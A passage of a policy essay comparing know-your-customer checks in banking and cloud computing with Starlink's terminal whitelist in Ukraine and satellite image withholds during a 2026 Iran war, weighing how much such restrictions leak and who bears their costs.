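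FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, took a similar view in 2019, saying that the measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate" because people fill in forms without judging the real risk. An AI company that collects a selfie from every customer could make the same mistake.

### How much criminal money the checks catch

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that anti-money laundering controls have less than a 0.1% effect on criminal finances. According to the figures behind this estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion that criminals make each year, and compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion. Official estimates cited by interest.co.nz are higher but still small, with a 2011 United Nations figure of 0.2% and a 2016 Europol figure of 1.1% for Europe.

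Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and that the findings cannot be definitive. The total amount of criminal money is especially doubtful. The drug-market researcher Francisco Thoumi called such totals "statistical pornography" at a panel described in Department of Justice Canada's *Expert Panel on Emerging Crimes*. Still, a more accurate total would probably not show that the controls work. Even if criminals laundered only $800 billion a year, the bottom of a range the UN has used, $3 billion would be less than 0.4% of that amount.

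A more serious objection is that interception is the wrong measure. *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a post on the money blog Moneyness, argues that anti-money-laundering controls also work by forcing criminals to move money in more expensive ways. It cites records that Dutch police seized from six operations smuggling drug money to Colombia between 2003 and 2011. Moving the cash by courier cost 10 to 15% of its value, while a bank transfer would have cost about 0.5%.

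If 1% of the $3 trillion in criminal money took a detour costing 12.5%, criminals would pay $3.75 billion, more than the authorities intercept. But about 80% of the money would have to take such detours for criminals to pay as much as businesses spend on compliance. Six cases that the police happened to catch cannot show how common the detours are. Readers of the post also pointed out that the fees go to other criminals.

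The controls may also help the police after a crime. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive, but found that the system helps law enforcement pursue criminal enterprises. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), banks' reports often add details to investigations of drug traffickers and people smugglers, or corroborate what the police already know.

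Whether the controls work therefore depends on what they are for. For *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) asked officials across the European Union about the policy's goals, and they gave many, from reducing crime to complying with FATF's own recommendations. The controls look weak as a way to keep criminals out of banks, but better as a way to leave a trail for investigators. An AI company's records could help investigators only if somebody with police powers wanted to use them.

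### Penalties and profits

Firms respond more to a threat from a regulator that can act on it than to an appeal to the rules. In the shell-company experiment, mentioning FATF's standards made almost no difference, and mentioning possible FATF penalties had no significant effect on offers without ID. When the email to American firms mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority, the share offering a company without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. But this threat mostly made firms stop replying and did not noticeably make them ask for documents.

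Large penalties have not made banks reliable either. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), the bank had failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years, though its programme looked adequate on paper. Nearly every large American and western European bank has paid fines for such failures. Handling criminals' money is often profitable, and studies find that large fines do not hurt banks' share prices.

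Badly designed liability can also lead banks to file useless reports. Suppose a report costs a bank $100 to file, and not filing carries a one in a thousand chance of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty for not filing is $1,000, so the bank reports nearly everything that looks odd, and investigators have more reports to search. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed giving banks more freedom to concentrate on serious risks and limiting enforcement to serious or systemic failures. That could reduce pointless reports but also weaken banks' main incentive to look for suspicious activity.

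An AI company generally faces no penalty for failing to identify a Chinese-owned customer in Singapore, so its only reason to check is to protect its models and reputation.

### A register to check against

A seller can ask a company who owns it, but a dishonest customer will lie. An official register would let the seller check the answer. Britain and other European countries set up registers of beneficial owners in the 2010s but did not require proof, and the British register listed a "Mr Jesus Christ" resident in "Heaven".

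The United States has largely given up on requiring companies to report their owners. Congress passed a law in January 2021 that required companies to report this information to FinCEN, and reporting began in January 2024. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. FinCEN also announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. Banks had hoped the database would help with their own checks, according to Sanneh's *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (2026).

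Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. A Chinese buyer can avoid this by forming a company in Delaware, because American companies don't have to report their owners, even foreign ones. Resellers of Claude reportedly already sign contracts through American shell companies. AI companies never had access to the ownership register, but the banks that handle their customers' payments could have used it. Anthropic must now enforce its ownership rule using customers' disclosures, commercial databases and its own staff's research.

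### Checks on rented computing power

Cloud companies have much of the information that KYC checks need, since they hold the customer's account and can see how much computing power it uses. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department's BIS proposed requiring them to check foreign customers, citing similar requirements in other industries. The proposal covered American sellers of infrastructure as a service (rented computing power and storage) and their foreign resellers. They would have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer and its beneficial owners, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024). Each provider would also have needed a written programme matched to its risks, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large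 AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal would probably have burdened American customers too, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone. It also seems not to have covered people who send questions to a hosted model, so OpenAI and Anthropic would not have had to check their own users.

Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and the department never finished the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. President Trump later revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule, the 2023 order on AI.

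The proposal resembled one published three months earlier in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). The paper recommended that the government set a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt most customers, and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones. The government would build the expertise to run the scheme with the industry and persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

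The threshold avoids one of the banks' problems. Banks have millions of customers and can look closely at few of them, but only a small number of organisations rent enough chips to train a leading model. A provider could question each of them as carefully as Leybold questioned buyers of vacuum furnaces. Without agreement with other countries, a customer who dislikes the questions could rent from a foreign provider, just as the buyer of a shell company can write to an agent in Delaware.

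According to BIS (2026), the November 2026 rule on data centres is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on chips. Morrison Foerster says that exporters need a licence under the rule only if they know that the data centre will give firms with a parent in China, or another country under an American arms embargo, more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

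This gives providers a reason to find out who owns their customers but doesn't prescribe how. Under export law, "knowledge" of something includes awareness that it is highly probable, so deliberately not asking is no defence. The rule also covers American chips abroad, including those in a Malaysian data centre. That makes it harder to avoid than one company's ownership rule, though a Chinese firm could still divide its work among unconnected data centres that each stay under the limit.

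Identity checks based on computing power would do little against distillation. The limit of 760 H100s already covers customers far smaller than a leading laboratory, since a cluster that size, at ordinary efficiency, would need about ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations. But a quarter of that cluster could probably fine-tune a model the size of DeepSeek V3 on 32 billion tokens within a few days.

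### Who pays for the checks

Much of the harm from these checks falls on honest customers. The Regulatory Review describes research by George Pavlidis of Neapolis University, who argues that rigid rules lead banks to close the accounts of higher-risk clients and to burden non-profit organisations. Global Anticorruption Blog reports that South Sudan has trouble getting international finance because it cannot comply with FATF's recommendations.

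The shell-company experiment shows how crude the screening can be. Firms replied to 55% of the low-risk emails but only 42% of those from the supposed charity consultants. An honest Lebanese consultant would have been ignored just as often. AI companies that judge risk by country may likewise turn away Chinese students and dissidents, and dissidents have particular reason not to hand over a passport.

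Information collected for one purpose also tends to be used for others. On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed confirming that banks may ask about the immigration status and work authorisation of a business customer's owners when other risks justify it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) notes that banks would also have to stop accepting taxpayer numbers, which many immigrants use, in place of Social Security numbers. WilmerHale advises banks to be careful, since later governments may examine whether they passed information to immigration enforcement. An AI company that stores photo IDs with users' chatbot conversations would hold more revealing information than most bank records contain.

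Some company agents legally supply "nominee" directors or shareholders, who appear in the records in place of the real owner. One Florida agent told a customer with the terrorism profile that lending a name and opening bank accounts would cost at least $5,000 a month, far more than the $30 or less that traders charged for a borrowed iris scan. That price would deter a student or a small reseller, but not an intelligence service.

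## Starlink and satellite images in wartime

In February 2026, SpaceX disconnected every Starlink satellite internet terminal in Ukraine that was not on the Ukrainian government's list of approved terminals, to cut off Russian troops. Like a hosted AI model, Starlink works only while its owner keeps providing it. Companies that sell satellite images can also stop delivering new ones at any time, but customers keep the images they already have.

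### Two armies on one network

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, and Western sanctions restrict such trade. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that Russian forces were using it anyway by the end of 2023. Nordsint (2026) traced imports that continued throughout 2025, with accounts registered in third countries, often in Europe. Knowingly serving the Russian army was probably never legal for SpaceX. As with the chipmakers, SpaceX's voluntary choice was how hard to look for such users.

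SpaceX blocked Starlink inside Russia, but terminals began to work as they neared the Ukrainian border. In *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*, a network engineer told Euromaidan Press that SpaceX knew exactly where its terminals were but could not tell whose they were. Ukrainian soldiers used the same equipment along the moving front, so blocking the whole area would have cut them off too.

Account records also did little to distinguish Ukrainian terminals from Russian ones. Ukraine had around 200,000 terminals by autumn 2025, but only half had come through official channels, as Kuragina (2026) notes in *Tethered to Starlink*. A terminal with a foreign account might have belonged to a Ukrainian unit supplied by volunteers or to a Russian battalion.

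The problem became urgent after Russia began using Starlink to steer attack drones in late 2025. The satellite link made the drones hard to jam and let their operators chase moving targets. On 26 January 2026 one of these drones circled over Kyiv for several hours. The next day a drone reportedly guided the same way hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people.

### A list kept by the government

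Ukraine and SpaceX first imposed a speed limit, and by 31 January terminals lost their connection above 90 kilometres per hour. This cut off drones but not terminals in trenches. Two days later Ukraine announced a list of registered terminals, and on 5 February SpaceX disconnected unregistered ones. Civilians could register at public service centres, and soldiers through the army's battlefield software.

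Ukraine's list excluded everyone the government had not approved, whereas a country block admits anyone who shows no sign of coming from a blocked country. Anthropic's list for Mythos Preview works the same way as Ukraine's, but Anthropic had to choose its customers itself. Ukraine knew its own soldiers and could prosecute people who registered terminals for the enemy.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, acknowledged that the list had cut off some civilians, according to prm.ua. But most Ukrainian users had registered in time, and an adviser to the defence minister reported no serious problems for the army, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2026).

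### What Russia lost

A Russian deputy defence minister claimed that the cut-off had not affected the drone forces. Pro-war Russian bloggers contradicted him, and one wrote that control over parts of the front had fallen back to its 2022 level. The Insider's *No connection* offers better evidence. Rubikon, an elite Russian drone centre, had regularly published footage of strikes 50 to 250 kilometres behind the front but published none in the weeks after the restrictions began.

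The figures on ground fighting are less convincing. Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 clashes on 1 February and no more than 200 a day over the following week. But the average for January and February was around 180 a day, so the 1 February count was unusually high. The fall also began three days before SpaceX disconnected the terminals.

Estimates of the land Ukraine retook in less than a week in mid-February range from 49 to more than 200 square kilometres. *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress by the US Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve, puts the total for January to March at about 400 square kilometres, roughly 0.3% of the territory Russia held. Ukraine had also moved large forces to the area, so Russia's loss of Starlink can explain only part of the gain.

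According to the same report, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the US European Command judged that the loss of thousands of terminals had left Russian capabilities "temporarily yet significantly degraded". Even so, the agency rated Russia's command system that quarter as more effective than Ukraine's.

The Special Inspector General found in its next quarterly report that Russian forces had largely restored their command and control by the end of June. The restriction therefore seriously disrupted them for at most 21 weeks. Ukrainian forecasts had been close. In March the analyst Ivan Stupak told Kitachayev (2026), for *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?*, to expect about three months of disruption, while a drone brigade commander had predicted six.

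Russia's replacements were clumsy at first. Units went back to radios and field telephones, laid cable, or linked Wi-Fi antennas in chains, and Ukrainian drone operators hunted the antennas and the people installing them. Volunteers also raised money for Yamal, a satellite service run by the Russian gas company Gazprom. Its satellites orbit at about 35,800 kilometres, compared with roughly 550 for Starlink's. Even at the speed of light, sending a command to a drone through them and getting a picture back takes about half a second, and a drone flying at 160 kilometres per hour covers some 20 metres in that time. Yamal's dish is also large enough to reveal a unit's position.

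Radios and Yamal satellites could replace Starlink for short messages, but not for steering a drone far behind the front. Chinese users who lost Google likewise could replace it for some tasks but not others.

### Attempts to get back on the list

Russia mainly evaded the list by having Ukrainians register terminals for it. It paid some and, according to Ukrainian officials, blackmailed the families of prisoners of war. One Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 cases where this worked in the first weeks. Ukrainian hackers exploited this demand by setting up a fake registration service, which collected almost $6,000 in fees and the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals.

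Stupak doubted that such registrations would become widespread, because SpaceX could see that a terminal was on the Russian side of the front. He seems to have been too optimistic. RBC-Ukraine's *Активував росіянам понад 1000 Starlink* (2026) reports that on 25 July Ukraine's security service arrested a man in Dnipro who had used other people's identities to get more than 1,000 terminals approved for Russia. The service then blocked all of those terminals. In October it arrested an 18-year-old over an attempt to activate another 148, according to 24 Канал's *Намеревался активировать 148 терминалов* (2026).

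Like bank identity checks that accept a borrowed name, the list could be passed using someone else's name. Nobody has published how many terminals Russia had before February, so we cannot calculate a leakage rate from the thousand. But that number was not trivial compared with the "thousands" that Ukraine and SpaceX had disconnected, and a single recruiter apparently arranged it.

Khimich concludes that a mass-market civilian service cannot reliably keep out military users, so governments must either restrict civilian sales or accept the risk. That is true if "reliably" means completely, but the list hurt Russia for some months while leaving most Ukrainian civilians connected, and arrests could remove the terminals that got past it.

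### Images of the Iran war

Two American companies, Planet Labs and Vantor (formerly Maxar's imaging business), restricted access to their satellite images of the Middle East soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet first delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 10 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. It wanted to prevent its images from being "tactically leveraged by adversarial actors" against allied forces and civilians. Both companies told reporters that no government had ordered the limits, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, though Planet had consulted experts inside and outside government.

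On 4 April Planet told customers that, until the war ended, it would withhold images taken since 9 March. The US government had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold", according to the statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post. Both companies have federal contracts, which gave them a reason to agree. The government could probably have compelled at least some of the limits, because American imaging satellites need a federal licence and the rules allow officials to restrict some systems for national security reasons. By making a request, it avoided having to use that power formally.

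The first delays probably provided most of the military benefit. A picture of parked aircraft helps an attacker for hours or days, and after two weeks the aircraft have often moved. An indefinite hold adds some protection for fixed sites, but it also hides the damage to them from everyone else. Journalists lost a way to check what both sides said about their strikes, and Hvylya, summarising an analysis in The Economist, reports that some business customers were furious.

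Planet withheld the pictures from all these people because it could not know which customer might pass one to Iran. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. SpaceX could be more selective because each Starlink terminal needs its own connection, whereas anyone can forward a picture.

During the war in Ukraine, American satellite image companies mostly supplied pictures freely. CSIS's *Extending the Battlespace to Space* describes an unprecedented flow of images to Ukraine and the public. The main interruption came from the US government, which in March 2025 suspended access to commercial images, including Maxar's, that Ukraine received through a government programme. It restored access within days.

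Other suppliers could replace much of what a state loses when a company restricts access. In January 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned the Chinese company Spacety, saying its radar images of Ukraine had helped Wagner, the Russian mercenary group. In April 2025 the State Department accused another Chinese company, Chang Guang, of supporting attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran. The evidence for the 2026 war is weaker. The American Bazaar (2026) reports only that some space specialists think Iran could be getting commercial images, including through America's adversaries. Chinese companies were able to supply such images, which Iran had an obvious motive to seek.

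### Leakage and substitution compared

The image companies had less leakage than Starlink because they withheld the images from everyone, so no middleman could pass them to Iran. Starlink had less substitution, at least for the first few months, because no other network offered Russian troops the same combination of speed, small antennas and resistance to jamming.

Suppose that in February a tenth of Russia's demand for Starlink got past the list and other systems served a third of the rest equally well. The restriction would then have denied Russia 60% of what it wanted (0.9 × 0.67). If other systems served four fifths of the rest by the end of June, that share would have fallen to 18%. If Iran could get three quarters of the images it wanted elsewhere, a restriction on images would have denied it only a quarter, even with no leakage. These shares are guesses, but they show how a restriction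 that leaked could accomplish more than one that didn't.

A worse side effect of the image restriction was that people Planet was not worried about often went without images. A foreign government may be able to buy from Chinese suppliers, but a newspaper or an aid group often has neither the money nor the contacts to do so.

### Power over a war

A company that can deny its service to one army can also deny it to the opposing army. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown in autumn 2022, during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the Kherson region, because he feared that a Ukrainian success would provoke a Russian nuclear response. No voter or ally had authorized him to make that decision. The table shows who made the main decisions about these services.

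| Date | Restriction | Who lost access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | Starlink shutdown near Kherson | Ukrainian forces | Musk, according to Reuters |
| March 2025 | Suspension of American satellite images | Ukraine | US government |
| February 2026 | List of approved terminals | Russian forces, some civilians | Ukraine and SpaceX |
| March 2026 | Delays on Middle East images | All ordinary customers | Planet and Vantor |
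| April 2026 | Indefinite hold on the same images | All ordinary customers | Planet, at the US government's request |
| October 2026 | Speed limit on military Starlink | Ukrainian forces | The White House, according to Reuters' sources |

The usual reply to the objection is that contracts and public rules can limit such power. SpaceX already sells a military version of Starlink, called Starshield, mainly through Pentagon contracts. Musk says the US government controls Starshield and decides how its customers may use it, which would mean the contracts took those decisions away from him.

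Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Starshield terminals began to lose their connections above about 160 kilometres per hour on 14 October 2026, without warning, and that the limit fell to between 60 and 80 the next day. Kuragina cites a Ukrainian monitoring project that recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the previous month's daily average. One day's count is noisy, and the true fall may have been smaller because drones that lose their connection also lose the footage that would show a hit. The share of Russian jet-powered drones that Ukraine shot down fell only from 77% to about 74%.

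Ukraine's own list had made it more exposed to pressure from Washington. A former adviser to the defence minister said that every terminal on a moving platform had needed to use Starshield since February (Antoniuk 2026, *Ukraine disputes Musk's claims of Starlink misuse as military connectivity restored*). The rule that kept Russian drones off the network therefore put Ukraine's drones on a service that Washington controls. Kuragina expects an independent replacement to take years. The February restriction was effective because Russia had no substitute for Starlink, and Ukraine's lack of one gave Washington the same leverage over Ukraine.

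A contract restrains whoever controls the service only if the user can enforce it, and Ukraine depends on contracts between the Pentagon and SpaceX. Helpful terms would include advance notice of any limit, approval by a named official, and a way to appeal. The February list came closer to a public rule, because Ukraine announced who had to register, how, and what would happen to everyone else.

No such rule was behind the October limits. Reuters' sources traced the order to the White House but did not name who gave it. The Wall Street Journal reported that President Trump had told Musk to lift the limits, and Trump denied having spoken to Musk about them. Ukraine announced on 24 October that service was back to normal, but by 12 November President Zelensky was reporting a speed limit of 161 kilometres per hour along the entire front. The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield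 for Ukrainian forces* (2026) reported that this limit was still in place on 24 November. American lawmakers and the European Commission have asked who is accountable.
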